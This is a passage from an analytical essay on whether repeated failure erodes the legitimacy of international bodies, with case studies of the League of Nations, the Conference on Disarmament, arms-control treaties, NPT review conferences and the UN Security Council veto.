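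These findings make it plausible that wide membership keeps an organisation alive while leaving it idle, but they don't establish it, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni measured survival and Gray measured activity in a different set of organisations. Many of Gray's were regional bodies with few members, so an organisation can become a zombie without a wide membership.

Cost is one way the two could be connected. If 190 governments split an annual budget of $10 million equally, each would pay about $53,000. Few finance ministers would start a diplomatic dispute to save that much, even if they thought the meetings were useless. Governments also often create new organisations instead of reforming old ones, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found. They can then move the important business to the new organisation and leave the old one open.

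### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The list included the UN climate convention, the UN Population Fund, the UN Peacebuilding Commission and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their weapons transfers.

The figure of 66 is correct, but it is not comparable with the roughly 200 withdrawals since 1945. The latter count covers only organisations formed by at least three states with a formal agreement and an independent secretariat. Many items on Trump's list are UN departments, funds or coordinating groups, which a country cannot formally leave while it remains in the UN. For these, the order meant ending American participation or funding as far as the law allowed.

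Some of the administration's reasons for withdrawing were about performance. It called the bodies redundant, badly run, wasteful or ineffective. Other reasons were about sovereignty and political aims. Officials accused the bodies of putting a globalist agenda ahead of American interests and threatening the country's freedom to govern itself. The order did not give a separate reason for each body, so we cannot count how many withdrawals were about performance.

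A government that objects to waste should be pleased if an international body starts to work better, but one that objects to the body's influence over its climate policy should be more worried, because a more effective body would constrain it more. Only the complaint about waste fits the argument that failure erodes legitimacy.

The American withdrawal from the WHO fits that argument better. Trump ordered it in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, separately from the 66. He accused the WHO of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from its members, and said the United States paid an unfairly large share of the costs. These are complaints about results and fairness, the two things Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks governments care about. But they are one government's public case for a decision it had already made, and other governments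 might judge the same record differently.

The United States remained in the UN and the NPT, even though the Security Council and the NPT review process are among the most obvious examples of failure at security. Such failure is therefore not enough to make it leave. A government may be least likely to leave bodies whose decisions it can block, even when they keep failing.

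## The League of Nations

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations to keep the peace, and its Covenant came into force on 10 January 1920. It failed to stop Japan, Italy and Germany from attacking other countries in the 1930s. Its remaining members dissolved it in April 1946, which rarely happens to large international organisations. If failure at security can destroy a body's legitimacy, we should expect to see that in the League's history.

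### Collective security under the Covenant

The League was the first worldwide attempt at collective security. In its Covenant (annotated in *The Covenant of the League of Nations* by the US State Department's Office of the Historian), members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against outside aggression (Article 10). They also promised to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League Council, and to wait three months after the result before going to war (Article 12). If a member went to war in breach of these rules, the others would treat it as having attacked them all and immediately cut off trade and financial relations with it (Article 16).

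The League had no army. The Council could recommend what forces each member should contribute, but no member had to send any. From 1921, members interpreted Article 16 as leaving each government to decide whether a breach of the Covenant had occurred.

Every member had one vote in the Assembly, while the Council consisted of the most powerful members and a few elected ones. Most decisions in either body required the agreement of every member present. A state accused of aggression could therefore block a decision against it if its accuser invoked Article 11, which covered any threat to peace. Its vote did not count if the accuser invoked Article 15, which covered disputes between members.

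The League was inclusive by the standards of its day, but it always lacked at least one indispensable state. Sixty-three states belonged to it at some point, and membership peaked at 58 in late 1934, not counting states that had already given notice of withdrawal. India had a seat despite being under British rule, but most colonised peoples had none. The United States never joined, because the Senate's vote of 49 to 35 in favour fell short of the two-thirds needed. Germany joined only in 1926 and gave notice in 1933, and the Soviet Union was a member from 1934 to 1939. Of the seven great powers of the time, no more than five were ever active members at once.

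### Manchuria, 1931–33

In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a section of railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and blamed the Chinese as a pretext to occupy the region. China appealed to the Council under Article 11. On 24 October the Council voted on a draft resolution, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Resolution Voted Upon by the Council of the League of Nations* (1931), that called on Japan to withdraw its troops to the railway zone by 16 November. Only Japan voted against it, but that was enough to keep it from being binding. The Council's president still declared it "adopted unanimously except for one vote", according to *The Report of the Assembly of the League of Nations* (1933), an editorial comment in a law journal.

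Observers already thought the League's standing was at risk. The Spectator's *The League and Manchuria* (1931) warned that if the Council simply gave the two sides three more weeks, it would go far to "forfeit its claim to public confidence". Lester (1931), the Irish delegate, was more hopeful in *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe*. He told Dublin that Japan had suffered a heavy moral defeat and that making a great power answer to the Council was already a substantial success. But he thought the Council would have to take further steps to maintain its authority if Japan had not withdrawn by the deadline.

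Japan did not withdraw. In December the Council appointed a commission of inquiry under Britain's Lord Lytton. By the time the commission reported, in October 1932, Japan had set up a puppet state called Manchukuo. The Lytton report recognised China's sovereignty over Manchuria and proposed detailed terms for a settlement.

China had meanwhile moved the dispute to the Assembly under Article 15, where Japan could not block a decision. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report based on Lytton's findings by 42 votes to one. It recommended that Japan withdraw its troops and that members refuse to recognise Manchukuo. Time's *The League Crushing Verdict* reports that Siam abstained and 13 members were absent or did not vote. One of the 13 was Abyssinia (now Ethiopia), which needed the League's protection itself two years later.

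A different voting procedure had therefore produced a decision, but the decision did not get Japan out of Manchuria. The Assembly did not find that Japan had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, so Article 16 did not apply. The Office of the Historian's *Resolution Adopted by the Assembly of the League of Nations* (1933) shows that the Assembly only set up a committee to follow the situation and help governments coordinate. Time reported that France, Italy and Czechoslovakia opposed even a suggestion in that committee that members discuss arms exports. Britain stopped issuing new licences for arms sales to both China and Japan, although Japan was much better armed. It let British manufacturers fill existing orders. The United States endorsed the Assembly's principles in general terms but made no commitment to act with League members.

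Japan gave notice of withdrawal in March 1933, but other governments did not abandon the League. Most members refused to recognise Manchukuo, although El Salvador recognised it in 1934. China appealed to the League again after Japan launched a full-scale invasion in 1937. According to a Council report (League of Nations, 1938), the Assembly found that Japan had broken its treaties, and Japan declined an invitation to accept a member's obligations for the dispute. China had few alternatives, so its appeal is only weak evidence that it still believed in the League's authority.

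### The World Disarmament Conference, 1932–34

The Covenant committed members to reducing their weapons to the lowest level consistent with national safety. The Council could draw up plans, but a limit applied only to governments that had accepted it. After years of preparation, some 60 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva in February 1932 to negotiate a treaty.

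The main dispute was between France and Germany. The peace treaty of 1919 limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, and the victors had said that German disarmament would make a general reduction easier. Germany now demanded equal treatment, which meant that the others had to disarm or let it rearm. France would not give up its advantage without firm guarantees of help against a German attack, which Britain was unwilling to provide. In December 1932 five powers, including France and Germany, endorsed "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". The wording included both countries' demands but did not reconcile them. France and Germany would have faced the same problem if they had met alone, so neither the size of the conference nor its voting rule explains the deadlock.

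Adolf Hitler came to power in January 1933. Germany left the World Disarmament Conference on 14 October and gave notice of leaving the League five days later. Its foreign minister said that the conference would not achieve its "sole object", general disarmament, because the heavily armed states were unwilling to disarm. This was almost exactly the erosion argument. But Hitler wanted to rearm, and a modest disarmament treaty is unlikely to have kept him in the League. The conference's failure still gave him a respectable reason for leaving, which may have made it harder for other governments to object.

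The disarmament conference held its last general meetings in mid-1934 without agreeing on a treaty, but the Soviet Union, Afghanistan and Ecuador still joined the League that September. Soviet writers had earlier described the League as an extension of British and French imperialism. The Soviet government now wanted allies against Germany and Japan, so its entry does not prove that it had come to see the League as legitimate.

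Britain negotiated on arms outside the League, signing a naval agreement with Germany in June 1935 that allowed the German fleet to grow to 35% of the size of Britain's.

### Abyssinia, 1935–36

Italy invaded Abyssinia on 3 October 1935, and this time the League acted quickly. The Council found within four days that Italy had violated Article 12. About 50 members then agreed to impose sanctions, which began in November. These members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also banned the export of some raw materials to Italy, but not oil, coal or steel. Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

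The League's sanctions against Italy were weak because Britain and France feared a war with Italy and hoped for its help against Germany, not because of the unanimity rule. A single outsider could also defeat an oil embargo. The United States was a major producer and was not bound by the Covenant, so American companies could have replaced some or all of the oil that members withheld. This gave the British and French governments a good reason to doubt that an embargo would work and a convenient excuse for not trying one.

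In December the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, secretly agreed on a plan to end the war by giving Italy a large part of Abyssinia. French newspapers revealed the plan, and the outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign. The two governments dropped it, but other members had learned that the League's leading powers were willing to reward the aggressor while officially imposing sanctions on it. Italian troops took the Abyssinian capital in May 1936, and members lifted the sanctions on 15 July.

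The British public apparently still had faith in the League after Manchuria. More than 11 million people took part in the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll organised by League campaigners in 1934–35, and over 10 million of them supported economic sanctions against an aggressor. Supporters of the League were more likely to take part, so the poll doesn't measure what share of the public agreed. But the numbers are too large to dismiss, and people angry about the Hoare–Laval plan blamed ministers for betraying the League rather than the League itself. At least part of the public thus held governments responsible, as Aron later did with the UN.

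On 1 July 1936 Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland declared that, as long as members applied the Covenant inconsistently, they would take this into account in applying Article 16. They stayed in the League but no longer promised to join sanctions regardless of what other members did. Their declaration is probably the best evidence that failure eroded the League's authority, because none of the seven was planning a conquest that the League might obstruct, and the reason they gave was the League's own record.

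### The signs in order

The table lists the main signs of erosion, apart from public confidence, which pollsters did not measure regularly at the time.

| Date | Event | Sign | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 1933 | Japan rejects the Assembly's report and gives notice | Disregarded decision and withdrawal | The League had condemned it |
| October 1933 | Germany gives notice | Withdrawal | It wanted to rearm |
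| June 1935 | Britain and Germany agree on naval limits | Forum shifting | Germany had left the League's conference |
| May 1936 – May 1939 | Ten governments give notice, and four of them later leave with unpaid dues | Withdrawal and withheld money | Some sided with Germany, and others may have wanted to save money |
| July 1936 | Seven European members qualify their duty to impose sanctions | Weakened commitment | They feared being drawn into a war |
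| September 1938 | Britain, France, Germany and Italy decide at Munich that Germany will get part of Czechoslovakia | Forum shifting | Germany and Italy had already left the League |

Before May 1936, only five governments had given notice and left for good. Costa Rica was the first, in 1924. Brazil left because it did not get a permanent seat on the Council. Japan and Germany left in the disputes described above, and Paraguay left in a similar one, having rejected the League's attempt to settle its war with Bolivia. Ten more governments left over the next three years. Italy, Hungary and Franco's Spain had close ties to Germany, and the other seven were in Latin America.

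This timing fits the theories in which a body's standing survives for years and then drops suddenly after a crisis. The League had failed seriously twice by 1934, but it still reached its largest membership, and about 50 states agreed to sanctions in 1935. The decline came after the sanctions failed. However, the danger of a European war was also growing rapidly, and small states might have retreated into neutrality even if they had respected the League as much as before.

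Whether a government paid its dues did not reliably show its attitude toward the League. Italy took no part in the League's work after giving notice of withdrawal in December 1937, but it paid its dues until its membership formally ended in December 1939.

### Failure or the great powers' aims

Japan and Italy left the League after it had opposed their conquests, so their departures do not fit the idea that failure drives members away. More effective opposition would have given them even more reason to leave. The Office of the Historian says that Germany, Italy and Japan all withdrew to free themselves from the Covenant's obligations. Their aims can therefore explain both the League's failure and their exit, even if their view of its right to act never changed.

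The same explanation does not work for the seven European states, which wanted the League to protect them and became less willing to support it once they saw that it could not. Voeten's idea of a focal point helps explain why. A small country that joined sanctions risked retaliation, so it made sense to take part only if the larger members did too. After Abyssinia, no government could count on that. The seven may still have believed that the League had the right to call for sanctions, but they no longer expected the other members to impose them.

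The failure in Manchuria may also have encouraged the next aggressor, Italy, which could see that the League's leading members would avoid a confrontation. But the Italian government had its own ambitions in Africa, and no one can know whether it would have acted differently in 1935 if the League had forced Japan to withdraw.

Historians disagree about how to judge the League. Maiolo and Robson write in *The League of Nations* (2025) that scholars after the Second World War mostly told a story of decline and fall. Susan Pedersen challenged that story in an influential 2007 essay. She accepted that the League could not coerce states, but argued that it helped spread international norms, some of which lasted, and trained the people who built later institutions. In an interview with Shenk in *Booked*, she said that the League was too closely tied to the victorious powers and their empires to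 manage the peace settlement effectively, and that America's absence had also harmed it. These weaknesses existed from the start, so on her account the League's authority was limited before it failed in Manchuria.

Maiolo and Robson argue that the League's overriding purpose was to preserve the dominance of the Western victors, by force if necessary, and that its language of peace and expertise concealed this. They reject both the view of the League as a noble failure and Pedersen's more favourable account. If they are right, the League's main legitimacy problem was injustice rather than ineffectiveness. Their argument is convincing about the colonies but less so about the small European states, which had their own reasons to want collective security and withdrew their unconditional support only when it failed.

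The League's record in the colonies shows how much its legitimacy depended on the audience. It supervised the mandates, territories that the victors had taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire. Pedersen told Shenk that this system made the peace settlement legitimate in the eyes of Western publics, but that most people living under it never accepted that claim. In Western Samoa, which New Zealand governed, 90% of Samoan men signed petitions for self-government. The League's commission sided with New Zealand, but the Samoans kept petitioning it. They were using the League to publicise their cause, and their view of it had little to do with whether it could stop wars.

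The League's end is enough to refute the claim that a body with wide membership will always survive failure, but a single case cannot establish that failure caused that end. The Depression, the rise of aggressive governments and the absence of the United States all contributed, and there was no body with the same members but a better record to compare it with. Governments also kept the League open after its failure in Abyssinia. Without a world war, it might have survived as a zombie organisation, still meeting in Geneva while the great powers settled security matters elsewhere.

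### The work that survived

The League did much more than try to prevent wars. It collected information on epidemics, helped governments stabilise their currencies and issued identity papers, known as Nansen passports, to refugees whom no state would recognise. The United States had rejected the League's security obligations but took part in much of this work. Its participation supports Brewer's point that a body's legitimacy varies by function.

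Political failure still affected these activities. James McDonald resigned as the League's high commissioner for refugees from Germany in December 1935, arguing that relief was not enough and that governments had to confront the persecution driving people out. Maiolo and Robson add that calling the League's work technical removed political choices from public debate. The work may therefore have seemed accepted partly because people had little chance to object.

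By 1939 officials wanted to protect the League's economic and social work from its failure at security. In August a committee under Stanley Bruce, a former Australian prime minister, proposed that a new central committee, open to non-member states, take charge of this work. At its December session, the Assembly approved the Bruce Report and condemned the Soviet invasion of Finland, and the Council expelled the Soviet Union. The war prevented the new committee from starting work, but the plan foreshadowed the UN's Economic and Social Council.

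Much of the League's staff and expertise passed to its successors. Pedersen traces the World Health Organization to the League's health organisation, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, to the League's committee on intellectual cooperation. A historian interviewed in Tufts Now's *A new book argues that our knowledge-based world was built on foundations* (2023) says governments also reused parts of the League in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. This continuity is some evidence that the League's technical work had kept its standing. But that work was easier than keeping the peace, since a health service could track epidemics without Germany's or Japan's consent to a new balance of power.

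Of the 44 remaining members, 35 attended the final Assembly in April 1946. They resolved to close the League, citing the UN Charter's creation of an organisation "for purposes of the same nature". They had not given up on the idea of a worldwide body for keeping the peace, although the new one gave five great powers a veto.

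## Nuclear and conventional disarmament forums

The League of Nations' members formally closed it, but the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has been failing for longer, still meets for 24 weeks a year. Its members have not negotiated a treaty since 1996, and governments have moved talks on several kinds of weapons to other forums.

### Consensus on procedure

The UN General Assembly recognised the Conference on Disarmament in 1978 as the world's single multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It has 65 members, about a third of the world's states, so it is much less inclusive than the NPT. But its members include all nine nuclear-armed states, whose warheads a nuclear disarmament treaty would have to cover, and three of those states never joined the NPT.

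Members of the Conference on Disarmament decide everything by consensus, including procedure. Each January they adopt an agenda, and then they have to agree on a programme of work, which sets up committees, defines their mandates and names their chairs. These decisions generally lapse at the end of the year, so continuing the work requires a new consensus. In 2024 members took from January until mid-June to agree on five committees, which could only hold discussions. In their decision, they acknowledged a "longstanding impasse on the commencement of negotiations on any agenda item", according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026).

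The proposal that has come closest to negotiation is a treaty to stop the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in warheads. Members agreed on a mandate in 1995 and set up a committee in August 1998, but they didn't renew the committee the next year. For several years China would accept these talks only alongside talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused. In May 2009 members finally adopted a programme of work that included the treaty. Pakistan then blocked the arrangements for carrying it out and has been the main opponent of negotiations since, arguing that a ban on new production would make India's larger stocks a permanent advantage. IANS's *India warns of rising global risks as arms control frameworks weaken* (2026) reports that India told the Conference in February 2026 that it still supports the negotiations, though India gives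 up little by supporting them while Pakistan is blocking them.

A single member can also block non-members from taking part. In 2019, 50 non-members took part in the Conference's work, the most in 20 years. In 2025, 32 asked to take part and members agreed on only 16, according to the annual report of the Conference on Disarmament (2025). The presidency, by contrast, rotates automatically. North Korea held it for four weeks in 2022, while under UN sanctions for its nuclear weapons. Buchanan and Keohane complained about a similar case, Libya's turn as chair of the Commission on Human Rights.

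The UN Disarmament Commission, a separate body in New York where every UN member can discuss disarmament, also works by consensus. In April 2026 its session stopped on the opening day. The United States wanted to remove a working group on emerging technologies from the agenda and argued that the UN was the wrong forum for them (Europa Press, *Suspendida la sesión de la Comisión de Desarme de la ONU*, 2026).

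### Two treaties under the same rule

The consensus rule cannot fully explain the deadlock in Geneva, because members negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention under it. A working group began in 1980, the talks lasted twelve years, and the treaty opened for signature in January 1993. It bans an entire class of weapons and provides for inspections. By 2023 the parties had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, more than nine-tenths of which was American or Russian.

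The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stockpiles. Several non-aligned members still had reservations about the final text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, but none objected strongly enough to block it. The consensus rule therefore did little harm once the states essential to a treaty wanted one and no other state saw a vital interest at stake.

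The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty met one of these conditions but not the other. In August 1996 all five recognised nuclear-weapon states supported the text proposed by the chairman of the talks, according to the United Nations' *Conference Delegates Discuss Action To Take on Report of Treaty Negotiating Panel* (1996). India blocked it, and its ambassador said in a United Nations (1996) press briefing that such measures took the focus away from eliminating nuclear weapons. India also objected to a clause that required 44 named states, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force.

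Australia then submitted the same text to the General Assembly, where India could not block it. "We regret that it had to be done this way," Australia's ambassador said (IPS, 1996). On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against and five states abstaining (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996).

The vote bypassed India's objection without resolving it. The clause about the 44 states remained, and the treaty has never entered into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, the United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea has carried out six tests since 2006. The other nuclear powers have apparently not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1996, but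 most of them had stopped before the Assembly voted, so the treaty can be only partly responsible.

The Conference also admitted 23 states on 17 June 1996, raising its membership from 38 to 61 (United Nations, *Conference on Disarmament Admits 23 New States as Members*, 1996). The larger membership may have made agreement harder, but India, Pakistan, China and the United States all belonged to the smaller body, so their disputes would have arisen there too. By the earlier consensus arithmetic, going back from 65 members to 38 would raise the chance of agreement only from 27% to 46%, which could not account for thirty years without a treaty. Members had also been blocking committees on other subjects during the test-ban talks, which the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, saw as a sign of "deep dysfunction".

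Pakistan held the presidency in August 2026, and its representative defended the Conference by citing its past successes. He said that when passengers can't agree on a destination, the bus is not at fault (APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026)). He was not a neutral judge, since Pakistan has blocked the fissile-material talks for most of the past two decades. His argument is still largely right about disarmament, because no rule change could make Pakistan stop producing fissile material. It is weaker on procedure, because under majority voting members could at least have started negotiating, and they might have learned what Pakistan would accept.

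### The UN Atomic Energy Commission

The UN Atomic Energy Commission failed even though it was small and could decide by majority. The General Assembly created it in January 1946, in its first resolution, to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and limiting nuclear energy to peaceful uses. It consisted of the eleven Security Council members and Canada.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In June 1946 its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority would be able to inspect any country, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

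The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban the weapons first, destroy existing ones within three months and work out controls later, and it would not give up its veto. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and halt its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up that monopoly before anyone could check whether others were building bombs.

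In December 1946 the Commission endorsed the substance of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the plan required Soviet participation and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Commission suspended its work in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet nuclear test, and the General Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

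This failure arose because two indispensable states disagreed. They would have disagreed just as much alone, so neither wide membership nor consensus can explain the failure. Some historians doubt that either government would have accepted any plan acceptable to the other. When the Assembly dissolved the Commission, it gave the subject to a new Disarmament Commission with the same twelve members, which soon deadlocked too. Governments had evidently not rejected the UN's right to deal with nuclear weapons, but the new forum did not help them agree.

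### Treaties made elsewhere

Since 1996, governments that could not get a treaty in one forum have repeatedly negotiated one elsewhere. Two of these efforts began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members also work by consensus. In May 1996 its parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. Norway began a similar process in 2006, after CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area.

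Like the test ban, the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, went to the General Assembly after consensus failed. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a UN conference in March 2013, and supporters took the text to the Assembly within a week. Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons avoided a consensus forum from the start and negotiated the treaty in 2017 at a conference that could decide by vote.

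| Treaty | How states adopted it | Parties, early 2026 | Important states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban (1997) | Without a vote in Oslo; 122 states signed in December | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Cluster munitions ban (2008) | 107 states, without a vote | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions | About 115 | United States, Russia, India |
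| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

Moving the talks produced an agreement every time. Whether it also made the talks more effective depends largely on whether their goal can be partly achieved without the states that stayed out.

A country that stops laying mines makes its own fields and roads safer even if Russia and the United States keep theirs. Parties to the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. They later rose with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Myanmar, and exceeded 6,000 in 2024. Clearance programmes and the end of several wars explain some of the earlier fall, so the treaty's share is uncertain. But the treaty very probably achieved more than another decade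 of CCW talks would have.

Even this success depended on what states outside the treaty did. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the danger from Russia, which had never joined and was using mines in Ukraine. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter on the UN's disarmament debates, had already listed such withdrawals among the year's main concerns. The withdrawals complicate the erosion argument. The landmine ban had a better record than any treaty from the Conference on Disarmament since 1996, yet it lost five members in three months, while the Conference lost none because it does not constrain governments and so gives them little reason to leave.

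The cluster munitions ban has a similar record. Its parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, but Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine from 2023. The Arms Trade Treaty has done less. The United States and Russia, neither of which is a party, together account for about half of the world's exports of major weapons. Some parties have also interpreted their duties loosely, including Britain and France, which kept selling arms to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen.

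The nuclear weapons ban has not removed any warheads, because no state that has them has joined it. Its supporters say they never expected quick results and want to stigmatise the weapons, as the landmine campaign stigmatised mines. That might work over decades, particularly in democracies, but there is no sign of it yet in the size of arsenals. The same division appeared in 2025, when a General Assembly committee adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. Six of the eight opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

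Shifting forums therefore helped most where willing states could achieve something on their own. The older forums also continued. CCW members still hold talks on autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, though without a mandate for a binding treaty (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

### The standing of an idle conference

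UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2024 that "something looks wrong" if it leads to no meaningful disarmament year after year, according to Global Issues' *Deadlock over disarmament 'not acceptable'* (2024). Few governments would disagree, but forum shifting is the only clear sign that the Conference's legitimacy has eroded. No member has left over the deadlock. Withholding money would be difficult because the Conference is funded from the UN's general budget, and it makes no decisions for members to disregard. Pollsters do not ask about the Conference, and most citizens have probably never heard of it.

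States have kept applying to join the Conference even after it stopped producing treaties. Of the 28 that have applied since 1982 and are still waiting, at least 17 did so in 1997 or later. Five others were admitted in August 1999, when members agreed on an expansion. No negotiations were under way at the time, and Iran, Pakistan and India had each delayed the admission of at least one of the five over the previous year. The Arms Control Association's *CD Adds Five Members* records that the American ambassador welcomed the new members but ruled out further expansion until the Conference had shown that it could do substantive work at its existing size.

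These applications fit Hurd's observation that governments seek seats in a body whose standing they value. But applying takes almost no effort, and a small state might want a seat in case negotiations resume. About 100 UN members do not belong to the Conference and have not applied to join. Most applications date from 2004 or earlier, so interest may have faded as the deadlock continued. However, the most interested states would have applied first anyway.

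Governments seem to accept the Conference as the proper place to discuss nuclear weapons but to expect little from it. It is a zombie by the definition used for the economic organisations Gray studied.

### Three failed reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT's review conferences have not been failing for as long, and the treaty they review imposes real obligations. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference failed over Iran's nuclear programme and the attacks on it. A different state was most directly responsible each time, so expelling or outvoting a single state would not have solved the problem.

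The draft that failed in 2026 was modest. Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that it would have reaffirmed commitments the parties had already made in 1995, 2000 and 2010. On the last day, the United States tried to save the paragraphs on improving the review process by proposing them as a separate decision. According to the United Nations, Japan supported the idea, but Russia rejected it and China objected to taking one part out of a package. The parties therefore could not agree even on how to make future failures less likely.

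Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three review conferences in a row had never failed before. Single failures were common, and the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed final document. France and China joined the treaty in 1992, two years after a failed conference, and the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. It is hard to explain why two indispensable states would join so soon after a failed review if such failures do serious damage to a treaty.

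No party has left the NPT since 2015. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003, and it did so to build weapons. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra 2026) describes the NPT as still one of the most widely adhered-to security treaties after 16 years of deadlock. Most non-nuclear members have good reasons to stay, since the treaty gives each of them some assurance that its neighbours are not building a bomb, and that assurance does not depend on a final document. Nakamitsu reminded reporters that the treaty's legal obligations remained in force.

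Membership is only one part of adherence, though. The nuclear-weapon states have made little recent progress on disarmament, and some are enlarging their arsenals. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Neither development has much to do with the failed conferences, since the nuclear powers are responding mainly to one another and Iran's refusal followed the bombing.

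The nuclear weapons ban is stronger evidence of discontent. In 2016, a year after the first of the three failures, the General Assembly voted to negotiate it, and many of its supporters had lost patience with the pace of disarmament under the NPT. But the ban's parties also stayed in the NPT. They doubt the nuclear powers' promises, and perhaps the review process, while still accepting their own duty not to acquire nuclear weapons.

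This stability could end quickly. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. If Iran or an American ally built a bomb, its neighbours might reconsider their membership, and they could readily justify leaving by pointing to years of failed reviews, as Germany did with the disarmament conference of the 1930s. So far the failures seem to have destroyed much of the review conferences' credibility but led very few parties to leave the treaty.

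### Keeping channels open

Defenders of these bodies argue that they are worth keeping even when they produce nothing, because rivals can meet there and resume negotiations when relations improve. When a reporter asked in February 2026 about possible arms control talks with the United States, China's foreign ministry said that its delegation was ready for active dialogue with other countries at the Conference on Disarmament that week. Pakistan's representative said in August that governments would struggle to rebuild the Conference if it did not exist. A Chinese ambassador made a similar argument in 2011, saying that it might be easy to move the fissile-material talks elsewhere but difficult for a new body to have the same effect (Reaching Critical Will's *Concluding plenary of the Chinese presidency*).

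The best evidence for this defence comes from the test ban, where an idle forum kept experts from rival countries working on a problem until their governments were ready to use the results. In 1976 the Conference's predecessor set up a group of scientists to study how a network of seismic stations could detect nuclear explosions. The group worked for twenty years, through some of the worst periods of the Cold War, and ran trials with stations in many countries. When negotiations began in 1994, diplomats could build on this work. The resulting monitoring system has detected all of North Korea's tests, even though the treaty is not in force.

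The Conference has no comparable achievement since 1996. The committees it revived in 2024 and 2025 discussed "areas of possible convergence", but expert groups set up separately by the General Assembly did most of the detailed work on a fissile-material treaty. The United States and Russia negotiated New START directly in 2009–10 and can also talk through their embassies, so the great powers might lose little if the Conference closed. Smaller members would lose more, because it is one of the few places where they can question all nine nuclear-armed states.

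An open channel can also give governments an excuse. A nuclear power under pressure to negotiate can point to the forum in Geneva, knowing that another member will block talks there. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, but it would help explain why states that disagree about nearly everything else keep praising the Conference.

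## The United Nations Security Council

Like the League of Nations, which it replaced, the United Nations has repeatedly failed to stop wars. More than eighty years after its founding, governments that want to send troops abroad still ask for its approval.

The UN is inclusive. Each of its 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, which can only make recommendations on questions of war and peace. The Security Council is not inclusive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), it has 15 members, five of them permanent (the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom) and ten serving two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, the Council acts on behalf of all UN members, and they promise to carry out its decisions, so at any time 178 states can be bound by a decision they had no vote on. A decision needs nine votes in favour and, except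 on procedural matters, no vote against from a permanent member.

### The purpose of the veto

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. The League had never had all the great powers as active members at once, and the three governments wanted to keep them all in the new body. Smaller states objected at the founding conference in San Francisco, where Australia proposed an amendment to narrow the veto. The amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, after the great powers made clear that there would be no UN without the veto.

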